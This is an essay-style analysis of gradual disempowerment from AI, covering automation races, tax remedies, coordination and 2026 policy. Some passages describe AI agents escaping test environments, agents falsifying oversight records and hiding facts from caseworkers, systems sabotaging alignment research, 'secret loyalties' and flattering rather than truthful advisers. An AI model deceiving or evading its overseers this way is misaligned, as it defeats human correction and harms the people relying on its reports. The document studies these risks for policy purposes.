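The ministry that runs the benefits agency has no competitors, so it could stop replacing caseworkers at any time if it accepted a larger budget. Most employers have less freedom to do this, because a competitor that replaces its staff can charge less. The success of policies for keeping human staff therefore depends on what employers' competitors do.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to companies that hand substantial control to AI systems. Investors also have a reason to move their money to firms that automate, because a person needs years of training, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. States compete in a similar way through defence and economic growth. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and co-authors, who wrote in a 2024 paper that under competition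 "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

A country that gives up some of the gains from AI to preserve its people's influence may grow weaker than its neighbours. The most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI will depend on international coordination. This coordination has to restrain the *race to automate*, in which each firm or state replaces people because its rivals do, though all might prefer to hold back.

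### Two firms and a tax

An invented game shows how this can happen. Two insurers sell similar policies, and each decides whether to keep its staff or automate. The table gives their yearly profits.

| | B keeps people | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A automates** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If firm B keeps its staff, firm A earns 14 by automating and 10 by holding back. If B automates, A earns 7 by automating and 4 by holding back. Automating is A's better choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both automate and earn 7 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each firm gains by breaking it.

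Now suppose the government charges a tax of 4.1 to any firm that automates. If B keeps its staff, A earns 9.9 by automating and 10 by keeping its own. If B automates, A earns 2.9 by automating and 4 by keeping its staff. Keeping staff is better in both cases, so neither firm automates and neither pays the tax. A tax of 3.5 would be too low, because a firm would still earn more by automating if its rival had not (10.5 against 10), so one of the two would automate.

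The tax stops working if B is a foreign company that doesn't pay it. B then automates regardless of what A does. A still prefers to keep its staff, but it earns 4 while B earns 14, and it may eventually lose its customers or move abroad. If the government drops the tax, A automates and earns 7. Charging B for its sales in A's country would help only if B sells enough there. If half of B's business is elsewhere, a charge at the same rate costs it about 2, and B still earns nearly 12 if it automates, compared with 10 if it holds back.

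### Why firms might lose by automating

The game assumes that both firms end up poorer when both automate, even though automation cuts costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) proposes that this happens because workers are also customers. A firm that lays people off saves their wages but reduces spending across its whole industry. It keeps all the savings, while its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

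In their model, s is what a firm saves by giving one task to AI, and ℓ is the spending the industry loses as a result:

s = w − c

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

Here w is the wage for the task, c is what the AI costs, λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost income that laid-off workers recover through new jobs or benefits. With N identical firms, the share of tasks that each firm automates and the share that would maximise their combined profit are:

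each firm's choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k

jointly best choice = (s − ℓ) / k

The number k measures how quickly tasks become harder to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3, seven firms and k = 1, so s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more if they stopped at 35%. The gap grows with the number of firms, because each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it bears all the lost sales.

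The same model nearly reproduces the two-firm game. If automation is equally easy for every task (k = 0), s is 10, ℓ is 12 and each firm starts with a profit of 10, then a firm earns 14 by automating alone, 4 if only its rival automates and 8 if both do. A tax of just over 4 again stops them from automating. Not automating at all is best for both firms only because ℓ is larger than s. When the saving is larger than ℓ, as in the illustration, some automation benefits every firm, but they automate too much.

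The game also shows why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reject several popular remedies. In their model, a universal basic income adds the same amount to every profit in the table, and a 50% tax on profits halves them all, to 5, 7, 2 and 3.5. Automating remains the better choice in both cases. Giving workers shares in their company narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for her also fails to close it, because she can bargain only with her own employer, while most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

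Agreements between firms fail because each member can raise its profit by cheating. If five of the seven firms coordinated, they would automate 45% of their tasks while the other two automated 65%. Firms can't easily see how much work their rivals have automated, and they can't undo a rival's investment after it has cheated. In the model, a tax works if it equals the harm each automated task does to other firms, here 0.30 per task. A tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records that competitors don't see.

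This is a theoretical result about one industry of identical firms at one point in time. It depends on laid-off workers losing income. If they found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. The basic model also assumes that owners buy nothing from the industry. If they spent half their profits there, each firm in the example would automate about 61% of its tasks, only slightly less than before and still far above 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement on the scale their mechanism needs has not yet happened.

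The tax also protects profits, which are a poor guide to people's influence. If AI became free, the share of automated tasks that is jointly best for firms in the example would rise from 35% to 65%, and the same tax would permit the increase. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas hope the tax can shrink as people retrain, but people worried about incentive-driven drift would want it to grow as AI improves. A government that cares about workers' incomes as well as profits would set a higher tax. If it gave workers a weight of one third and owners two thirds, it would allow no automation in the example. The amount of automation a government permits therefore depends on how much weight it gives workers, which drift reduces.

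### What a government could tax

A tax office would also have to decide what counts as automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review, reports doubts about whether governments can define, administer or justify taxes on robots and automation. South Korea's policy, often described as the first robot tax, changed the country's tax credit for investment in automation. One study cited in the review suggests the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, but changing a credit is easier than measuring how many people a piece of software has replaced.

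One alternative is to tax the tokens that AI models process. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such a tax rises with use and can be audited, whereas a levy triggered by layoffs is hard to audit. But a caseworker who uses AI to translate a claimant's letter would pay the same rate per token as a ministry that uses it to replace her, so the tax would discourage even uses that make people more valuable.

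In the model that Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) present in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, the best time to start taxing AI is when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. Labour statistics might show when this happens, but a tax introduced then would come late for people whose influence depends on office work.

Foreign competition is a problem for any of these taxes. Critics argue that a tax on AI providers subsidises providers abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) examines this objection for Britain. A tax on the provider or its computing power loses revenue as the servers move overseas, but a levy on the value that customers in Britain get from AI doesn't depend on where the servers are. That levy still shrinks its own tax base somewhat, because companies supply less AI when the government taxes it.

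A levy on customers can cover AI services bought from abroad, but not the foreign insurer in the game, which automates in its own country and exports finished policies. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a charge at the border, like those some governments use in carbon policy. Officials would then have to estimate how much work a foreign company had automated, without access to its payroll.

### Companies that trade with each other

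The firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* share an interest in restraint because they lose customers. That interest would weaken if automated companies could sell to each other instead. Critch and Russell (2023) describe such a chain of companies, which they call the "production web", in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI.

Their story begins with software that helps managers run a company. The managers discover that it can do almost all their work. Engineers get a similar tool, which also improves the software itself. Within a few years, a combination of software and robots can do almost any job. Output soars, prices fall, and many people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. Some companies try to keep human workers at the centre of their operations, but they can't match their competitors' prices, and most go out of business.

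Automated companies in mining, construction, energy, freight and precision manufacturing then begin to supply one another, and together they can run without outside input. Their goals are a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors can't follow the records, and even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on these companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

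Critch and Russell break the story into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is still helping its users.
2. Competition pushes institutions to hand over control, both to work faster internally and to trade with other institutions that are equally fast.
3. People can't agree on when, or how much, to slow down.
4. Once the companies form a closed loop, neither production nor sales give them a reason to protect people.

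The second step gives companies in the two-firm game another reason to automate. A company that keeps people may lose business even if its prices are competitive, because automated customers prefer suppliers that negotiate as quickly as they do. The fourth step changes the payoffs. If automated companies can replace lost household spending with sales to each other, each insurer might earn 12 when both automate, instead of 7. Neither would then want an agreement to hold back, both would lobby against the tax, and all the losses would fall on people outside the companies.

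No one has observed a closed loop of this kind, and the story depends on robots that can do nearly all physical work. Critch later gave a personal estimate, not the output of a model, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. In 2024 he saw an additional 50% chance that, after developing highly capable AI, humanity would gradually cede control in a way that led to extinction, and he placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040. A weaker version of the story, in which a growing share of trade takes place between automated companies, is easier to believe and would still reduce the influence of household spending.

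Critch and Russell call for "effective regulatory foresight and coordination", with food safety as a precedent. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage people's mental health, although nobody notices it in a single meal. Regulators dealt with this by classifying and testing products and requiring shops and pharmacies to keep readable records. Record-keeping rules fit the production web story well, since its auditors fail partly because they have no records they can read. Testing fits less well. An inspector can measure the lead in a tin of fruit, but each company in the production web might pass every inspection, because the danger lies in the pattern of trade between them. A regulator would need to track that pattern, for example by requiring companies to report what share of their sales goes to other companies with no human decision-makers.

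### Whether a few players could agree

Davidson thinks restraint would be much easier than these stories suggest. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he points out that only a few states and a small number of companies lead in AI, and that dozens of people control them. Governments can regulate companies. If developers have solved alignment, honest AI advisers will warn leaders about what is coming and help them reach agreements. Above all, the same players will meet repeatedly, which can make cooperation stable.

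The two-firm game gives a way to check the last claim. Suppose each firm keeps its staff as long as the other does, and automates permanently if the other cheats. A cheat earns 14 in the first year and 7 in every later year, while a firm that keeps its word earns 10 every year. Let d be how much a firm values next year's profit compared with this year's. Averaged over time, honesty pays if:

10 ≥ 14 × (1 − d) + 7 × d, which means d ≥ 4/7

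Cooperation can last if each firm values next year's profit at 57% or more of this year's, and most companies do. Davidson's argument holds even when cheating is hard to detect. If firms value next year's profit at 90% of this year's, cooperating is still more profitable if cheating can go undetected for five years, but not for six.

Mutual restraint fails if cheating brings a lasting advantage. If the first firm to automate earned 11 a year after its rival found out, instead of 7, it would break its promise however patient it was, because keeping the promise would earn it only 10 a year. AI companies have reason to expect such an advantage if today's systems help build better ones. An insurer that replaces its call centre probably doesn't, since its rivals can buy the same software the following year. But there are thousands of insurers and other employers, far more than the few players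 Davidson has in mind. For them, governments would have to set the rules at home and then reach an agreement with one another.

States would also need to check that others were complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how experts did this under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked identical to the permitted SS-25, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. No comparable physical measurement shows what an AI system will do. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may change while diplomats negotiate. Even nuclear agreements are fragile. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

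Counting employees is easier than inspecting a model, because tax offices already have payroll data. A treaty on replacing workers with AI might therefore be easier to verify than one on training AI, at least for civilian jobs. States would be much less willing to reveal how many soldiers or intelligence analysts they had replaced.

Davidson also gave reasons to doubt his argument. Hundreds of people might have to agree, and democratic checks and balances make it harder for them to act together. They would not expect to die, so their selfish reasons to act might be weak. Old enmities could lead them to refuse deals that benefit both sides. One country's AI couldn't verify another country's AI without seeing its training data and code, and the country being inspected would fear that the inspecting AI would pass on its secrets. Davidson still expects power to be concentrated enough to make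 coordination easier.

In a comment on his post, one of Kulveit's co-authors added that cooperation creates a gain with no obviously correct way to divide it. Suppose an agreement would produce 20 in total, while in an all-out race the leading state expects 9 and its rival 5. The leader can argue for splitting the extra 6 equally, which gives it 12 and its rival 8. The rival can argue for 10 each. Both states would do better under either deal than by racing, but they might still fail to agree. The co-author also imagined leaders who accept a hundred years of wealth and power and then let their AI do as it pleases. In the repeated game, these are players with a low d. They also force more patient rivals to compete, because a patient player has to stay powerful in the short term to have any influence later.

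Davidson is probably right that a few leaders could protect themselves when cheating is visible and gives no permanent lead. But he expects power to become concentrated, and his argument explains only why those leaders would not lose control. It is consistent with an agreement that keeps a few dozen people in charge of economies that no longer need anyone else. The benefits claimant would have no part in negotiating that agreement and would gain from it only if the leaders wanted her to.

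### What the 2026 measures restrain

Several measures in 2026 tried to slow AI or share control over its pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI did pause some training on its own in August and September, after its agents broke out of their test environments. A company may slow down alone when its own system threatens it, but replacing staff with AI seldom creates such a threat.

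On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 signatures. Simon Willison, a software developer, later reported 1,324, including those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Mowshowitz notes that the signatories asked for a way to coordinate later, not a slowdown now.

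The signatories' reason, in the passage Reece (2026) quotes, is that society may need the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Fortune (2026) describes the letter's language as careful and slightly vague, and reports that one of the researchers' main concerns is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. "Automated AI development" means AI doing the signatories' own work, but they object to the speed and danger that might follow, not to researchers losing their bargaining power.

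Governments have already held back some models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had triggered the earlier restrictions. These cases show that a state can quickly restrain a leading company when it considers a system dangerous.

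In September, Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry would coordinate its pace, and countries would cooperate globally. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Starting with evaluators makes sense because a company loses little by admitting them if its rivals don't, but it could lose its position by slowing down alone.

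The White House accord of 29 September commits companies to less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and does not limit the pace of development or the replacement of workers with AI. Auditors might still make a later agreement easier to verify.

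A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, which Axios covered in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Arms control specialists would call these confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation without agreed limits. They could help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but they don't stop either government from replacing its officials with AI.

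New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also concerns dangerous systems. It requires developers of the most advanced models to write safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to protecting people's role in decisions, because it requires human oversight of AI systems used for purposes such as hiring or deciding who receives public benefits, though the aim is to protect the health, safety and rights of the people affected. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

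None of these measures limits how many people an employer may replace. Even California's law on AI-only firing regulates how a company decides to dismiss someone, so a manager could still dismiss a whole department and buy software to do its work. Slowing frontier AI development might delay replacement, since employers would wait longer for systems that can do the harder jobs. But companies could use the delay to install existing systems, and could replace more people in a year without better models than in the year before.

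### Drift without competition

Douglas thinks that even a worldwide agreement to stop racing would not end the drift. In a list of research projects that followed the gradual disempowerment paper, he worries that readers who took its argument to be mainly about competition will think controlling competition is a full solution. Society already contains many patterns that expand their own influence, and some would do so even without competition. Technology can also strengthen one drive within a person at the expense of the others, as certain drugs do, even when nobody gains a competitive advantage from it.

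The benefits agency is an example of drift without competition. The ministry replaced its caseworkers to save money and reduce waiting times, although no other agency was competing for its claimants. Kulveit and colleagues identify another motive for governments to automate. AI systems that stay under control don't take bribes, build up independent power or refuse orders for reasons of conscience. This would appeal even to a ruler with no foreign enemies.

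Douglas asks what would remain unsolved if a single, powerful world government could regulate competition. In the two-firm game, such a government would remove the untaxed foreign rival, and both insurers would keep their staff. It could also stop a closed loop of automated companies from moving to whichever country had the weakest rules. These gains would be large, but in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, a monopolist with no competitors still automates 35% of its work, and 65% if AI becomes free. A world regulator that cared mainly about prosperity would allow a similar amount of automation.

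Officials inside the regulator would also compete with one another. Douglas mentions coalition building, flattery and vote-buying as forms of competition within governments. An official who used AI could win allies more effectively than colleagues who relied on their own judgement, which would give those colleagues a reason to use it too. People would also still make private choices about using AI, and a ban on racing would not change what they like. Many users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave high ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs.

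Creating such a government might itself cause a war, and it would concentrate power. Douglas guesses that a smaller step, merging AI development into one national laboratory, would probably reduce racing and the risk from misaligned AI, but might make a coup more likely and weaken citizens relative to the state. Under a world regulator, people could no longer escape a bad government by moving to another country, as they sometimes can now, and governments could no longer learn from their neighbours' mistakes.

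Its funding could make this worse. In the two-firm game, a tax that works raises no money, because neither firm automates. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, the tax allows some automation and collects 0.30 on each automated task. If AI became free, the automated share would rise from 35% to 65%, and the tax would raise nearly twice as much. A regulator funded by this tax would gain as people lost their work. Like a state funded by oil, it would not depend on people's work for its revenue. If it were funded by taxes on wages instead, its budget would shrink as people were replaced, which would give it a reason to enforce its rules.

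## Whether one agenda could replace the other, and where they conflict

Taxes on automation, protected jobs and treaties all have drawbacks, and a world regulator could itself become dangerous. These measures would be hard to justify if solving alignment also prevented drift. Davidson comes close to that view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He finds gradual disempowerment a useful way to look at two other risks, misaligned AI and power concentration, but doubts that it is an important risk of its own.

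### Davidson's argument step by step

Davidson's post consists of rough notes that he wrote after a couple of days' reading. As a chain of premises, his argument runs like this:

1. When wages disappear, people still own the capital. Competition doesn't force them to give it up, because an owner can compete perfectly well by letting AI systems make money for her without supervision.
2. People with money decide which films, news and ideas succeed, even if AI makes all of them.
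3. People who hold office or run the leading AI companies keep their power as long as the AI systems obey them.
4. Once developers have solved alignment, these people can have truthful advisers that warn them where their policies are leading.
5. There are only dozens of them, so they can agree to stop before they lose control.

If all five premises hold, ordinary incentives can take power from most people, but they can take it from everyone only if AI systems are misaligned. Davidson accepts that there are coherent stories in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved, but he guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He finds it hard to see concretely how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would lose power. He suggests that, at worst, they could sit in a bunker during a fierce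 economic or military contest and afterwards control whatever their AI systems had won.

The earlier disputes over capital ownership and repeated bargaining gave some support to premises 1 and 5 for a few owners and leaders, but not for the public. Premise 2 is weaker. Davidson expects culture to correct itself, because people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy people who flourish. Kulveit replied that this treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them, so whoever makes most of the culture also shapes what buyers want. He claimed, for example, that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no money influence what Elon Musk thinks.

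Davidson answered that people will own the AI systems that make culture. But a commenter who replied for Kulveit pointed out that a company that sells attention earns more from addictive content whoever owns its shares. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave high ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, which counts against the idea that customers reliably choose what is good for them.

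Premise 3 depends on whether formal power stays real. Kulveit's counterexample is the British monarch, in whose name the state still acts, though the monarch has little real power. A commenter objected that kings lost their power through force and the fear of it, rather than through gradual, peaceful change. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. On that reading, AI systems would have to seize some countries by force before others surrendered peacefully, which is much closer to the influence-seeking AI scenario.

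The commenter conceded that persuasion also mattered, since aristocrats read Voltaire and other writers who argued against their privileges. The royal court put up with Voltaire because few writers were as witty. If AI makes witty writing easy to produce, people who want to keep power could get equally entertaining writing that takes their side. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI culture will simply persuade humanity to give up its power, but it assumes that people will recognise which side a text is on.

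### What "aligned" has to mean

Kulveit's main reply to Davidson was that the argument depends on the meaning of "aligned", which is left undefined. If an aligned AI system is one that "does what the developer wants and approves" and settles conflicts between the developer's wishes without doing anything egregiously bad, he thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require misalignment. If an aligned system is one that carries out what humanity would want after long reflection, he agrees that they do. The benefits agency example shows how much the answer depends on the definition.

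| What "aligned" means | What the agency's agents do | What happens to drift |
|---|---|---|
| They do what the ministry wants | Apply the rules correctly while the number of caseworkers falls to 40 | It continues, as in version B |
| They also tell claimants the truth and serve each claimant's interests | Warn claimants that they are losing their last ways to contest a rule | People see it coming, but may have little left to bargain with |
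| They do what humanity would want after reflection | Refuse to help the ministry escape accountability, if people would object on reflection | It stops, by definition |

Developers' work on oversight and honesty mostly aims at alignment in the first sense, which matches Christiano's definition of intent alignment. Davidson's fourth premise requires something closer to the second. He told Kulveit that he disagreed even if alignment is meant in the first sense, and that he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. Another commenter pointed out that AI systems aligned in the first sense wouldn't seek power either, so the comparison is between the risk of failing to align AI and the risk that remains if alignment succeeds.

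Kulveit expects AI systems inside an institution to serve the institution. He doubts that states and large companies have a few dozen people truly in control, and thinks the person nominally in charge is often more like the institution's servant. In his view, if a government's AI systems are loyal to the state in general, officials end up approving decisions that no human made. If they are loyal to a president, the country has moved from a republic to a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight.

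Davidson asked why leaders wouldn't notice the systems overruling them and change the systems' goals, and why a system loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal aim of protecting its people. Kulveit's side therefore has to show that an institution can drift away from the interests of everyone at the top, and that none of them can correct it. Davidson's side has to show that people with formal power will notice in time, get honest advice and act on it.

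Take a minister who wants to restore hardship exceptions. She can order it, and aligned agents will obey. But she learns what it would cost from those agents, the finance ministry's agents object, and her party's AI adviser tells her she will lose votes. She has real power over any single rule, and much less over the direction of the whole. I'd expect this to leave her constrained, as ministers are now, and far from powerless. -

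The remedies for drift that would help the claimant are much the same whether 50 people or nobody ends up in charge. Davidson finds drift much more convincing when it leaves a small elite in power. He notes that this differs from a coup, because the elite need only let markets, competition and cultural change run their course. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, sketched such an ending in a piece published by 80,000 Hours. In it, elections continue, the candidate who offers the most material benefits wins, and a small group of oligarchs decides on foreign policy and investment.

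### Almost aligned AI

Davidson takes one version of drift more seriously. In it, AI systems don't seek power but stay somewhat misaligned for years, as in Part I of Christiano's story. He doubts that this middle state would last. Developers would set millions of very capable AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a person, and he sees three ways this could go:

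- The systems are aligned enough to make progress. Each generation then does better alignment research than the one before, until the problem is solved.
- The systems sabotage the research and hide it, which is the influence-seeking problem again.
- The systems care only about their own rewards. They neither help much nor cover their tracks, so people probably notice and try to fix them.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues partly support this argument. Their agents improved other models, but only on faults that a benchmark could score. A middle state could therefore last longest where the aim is hard to measure, as with preserving human influence.

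Davidson also built the best case he could against his own view. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs, and hundreds of firms adapt their models. To keep up, owners have to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends. People adopt beliefs that justify this, such as the idea that AI systems are worthy successors, and take warnings as attacks on their status.

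He then retold the same story, assuming alignment was solved. Companies could make truthful AI but don't, because truthful AI makes them look bad and customers prefer flattery. Eventually even their own staff have no truthful system to consult. The few people who insist on the truth control less than 1% of wealth and lose every vote.

He found this more convincing than he had expected, but didn't consider it a large threat. AI systems have to be accurate wherever customers can check, and that accuracy might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also have strong reasons to want honest systems for themselves. The story still reveals a weakness in premise 4, which assumes that leaders who can have truthful advisers will choose them.

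### Whether drift can wait

Someone who accepts that drift is a real risk might still leave it for later. Davidson argues that an AI takeover or a coup may become apparent too late for people to respond, and that the AI systems or people behind it will resist. Drift is slower, on this argument, so people will understand it much better once it has begun and can use powerful AI against it. They will also have a shared reason to act if everyone is losing. Douglas lists a related objection from readers of the gradual disempowerment paper, who argued that humanity will naturally have an incentive to solve these problems, so extra effort should go to other existential risks.

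But drift can remove the means of correcting it. An agency with no experienced caseworkers can't train new ones, even if the ministry sees its mistake. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a companion to its profile of gradual disempowerment, makes the same point about strikes and uprisings, which lose their force once machines do the work. It adds that very fast change could make elections too infrequent to matter much.

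A small calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Suppose that, with people's present influence intact, a remedy would have a 20% chance of working, and that each year of learning adds 4 percentage points. Suppose also that people lose 8% of their present means of correction each year:

chance of success = (0.20 + 0.04t) × (1 − 0.08t)

Acting now gives 20%. Acting in year 4 gives 0.36 × 0.68, or about 24%. Acting in year 10 gives 0.60 × 0.20, or 12%. Waiting four years is therefore better than acting now, but waiting ten is worse. Waiting even one year helps only if learning adds more than about 1.7 percentage points in that year. Davidson can reply that AI will speed up the learning, but AI also speeds up the loss.

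Some remedies can also be postponed longer than others. Douglas thinks the hardest theoretical problem is how a civilisation and its members shape one another's aims. His best guess is that people will have to wait for aligned, fairly general AI systems to solve it, though he sees no harm in trying earlier. He worries that a solution might set off a scramble for power, and wants it to arrive while people still have a decent amount of influence. That research can therefore wait, but keeping enough trained caseworkers can't. Baseline measurements are also urgent, because in 2036 nobody will be able to test how well the caseworkers of 2026 decided difficult claims.

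### Whether people would push back

Waiting would be safer if people could be relied on to resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which modest harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it.

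Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–1834. Today, unions in the creative industries bargain and strike over AI, and the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Psychologists also find that people try to restore a valued freedom when they feel they are losing it. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people who depend on AI companies facing a movement of people AI has pushed aside.

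He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, China's Communist Party controls deployment more tightly, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. He doubts that one smooth process would disempower people everywhere. He uses the term *social singularity* for a break in politics that might happen before very advanced AI arrives, because people expect it. People alarmed by a forecast of disaster could then act to prevent it.

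Jedlička identifies a real gap, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt mainly to argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress it. But his evidence is less reassuring about whether revolt would help. He grants that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can entrench the people it opposed. He also notes that some risks become clear only once they are deeply established, as with fossil fuels and climate change, and that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupts.

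Some of his mechanisms would strengthen support for AI. In a study he cites, children formed bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak. Adults who grew up with such companions might vote to protect them.

Jedlička gives mechanisms and historical parallels but no probabilities, so his critique can't show that drift will correct itself. It does suggest that a correction is most likely early, because workers can strike only while employers need them. Resistance at the agency would be more effective while it has 600 caseworkers than once it has 40.

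### If influence-seeking AI were common

Remedies for drift could fail to protect people if many AI systems were secretly seeking influence. Suppose the agency's agents are those of version A. The ministry calculates its index of human decisions from records that the agents keep, so the agents can falsify it. Caseworkers review files that the agents have assembled, so a deceptive agent can leave out a fact that would make a caseworker object. A claimant's AI representative may run on the same underlying model as the ministry's agents and share their hidden aim.

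80,000 Hours describes a human counterpart to the last problem, "secret loyalties," in which a small group trains AI systems that seem to behave as intended but covertly serve that group. In its hypothetical scenario, two AI companies propose a merger that would give them control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it, and the advisers, most of which run on those companies' models, argue persuasively that the merger serves the nation.

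Davidson similarly argues that if alignment isn't solved, competition pushes people to rely on misaligned systems, and wealth, public office and honest advice all protect them much less. Any remedy in which AI acts or reports on people's behalf therefore needs the oversight agenda to succeed first.

Remedies that keep people in their roles depend less on trusting the AI. A payroll office can count caseworkers without relying on an agent, and a caseworker who telephones a claimant gets evidence that the agent didn't select. Keeping staff also speeds recovery. At the training rate used earlier, an agency that discovered the deception with 250 caseworkers left could have more than 1,000 within one year. With 40 left, it would need two years. These measures can't reveal what an AI system wants, but they limit how much influence it can take and how long the damage lasts.

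### One laboratory or several

Some policies reduce one risk and increase another. For example, Douglas expects a single national laboratory to ease racing but make a coup more likely. He also thinks it would reduce misuse, while leaving society with less practice at defending itself against AI. 80,000 Hours agrees that a sole developer would have no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, but warns that the struggle to become one could raise the stakes and make powerful people take greater risks.

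Replacing several AI companies with a single laboratory could also raise or lower the risk from influence-seeking AI. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 10% chance of deploying a deceptive system, and a careful single laboratory has a 5% chance. With five companies, the chance that at least one deploys a deceptive system is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, but the chance that all five do is one in 100,000. With one laboratory, there is a 5% chance that every advanced system in the country is deceptive, with no rival's model available to check it. The single laboratory is safer if one deceptive system is enough for disaster, but five companies are safer if several honest systems could contain it. Real companies use similar methods and data, so their failures wouldn't be independent, and the two figures for five companies would be closer together.

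Shared control might keep some of the benefit with less danger. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that several countries govern any national project to build superintelligence, under rules that expire unless members renew them. His model is Intelsat, the US-led organization that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later and took another four years. An expiry date protects members only while they could still manage without the project, so it would work best if they kept some computing power and expertise of their own.

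Government control of AI companies involves a similar trade-off. 80,000 Hours notes that closer supervision could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. It suggests spreading access to the best AI capabilities as widely as is safe. Where wide access is too dangerous, developers could limit access to several trusted bodies, such as legislatures and auditors. At the agency, the appeals tribunal would then have a model as strong as the ministry's.

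### When to hand decisions to AI

The agendas conflict most directly over delegation. Davidson thinks people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could do better on every count. Letting it make decisions might even increase people's effective control, because events would turn out more as they wished. He doesn't mind if AI systems do almost all the work and make almost all the decisions, as long as the results are what people would have wanted.

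Those concerned about drift see that arrangement as the harm itself. It gives people good results, as Oberman's kind adviser does, but once the institution's aims change, people can't object.

Successful oversight could even speed up the loss of human influence. 80,000 Hours lists fear of misaligned AI among the things that might keep power distributed, because it slows deployment and makes would-be dictators afraid to rely on AI. Good audits weaken that fear. In the earlier audit example, a clean result lowered the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 2%. A ministry that refuses to delegate when the chance is above 5% would keep its caseworkers before the audit and start replacing them afterwards, so claimants would lose the people they used to argue with.

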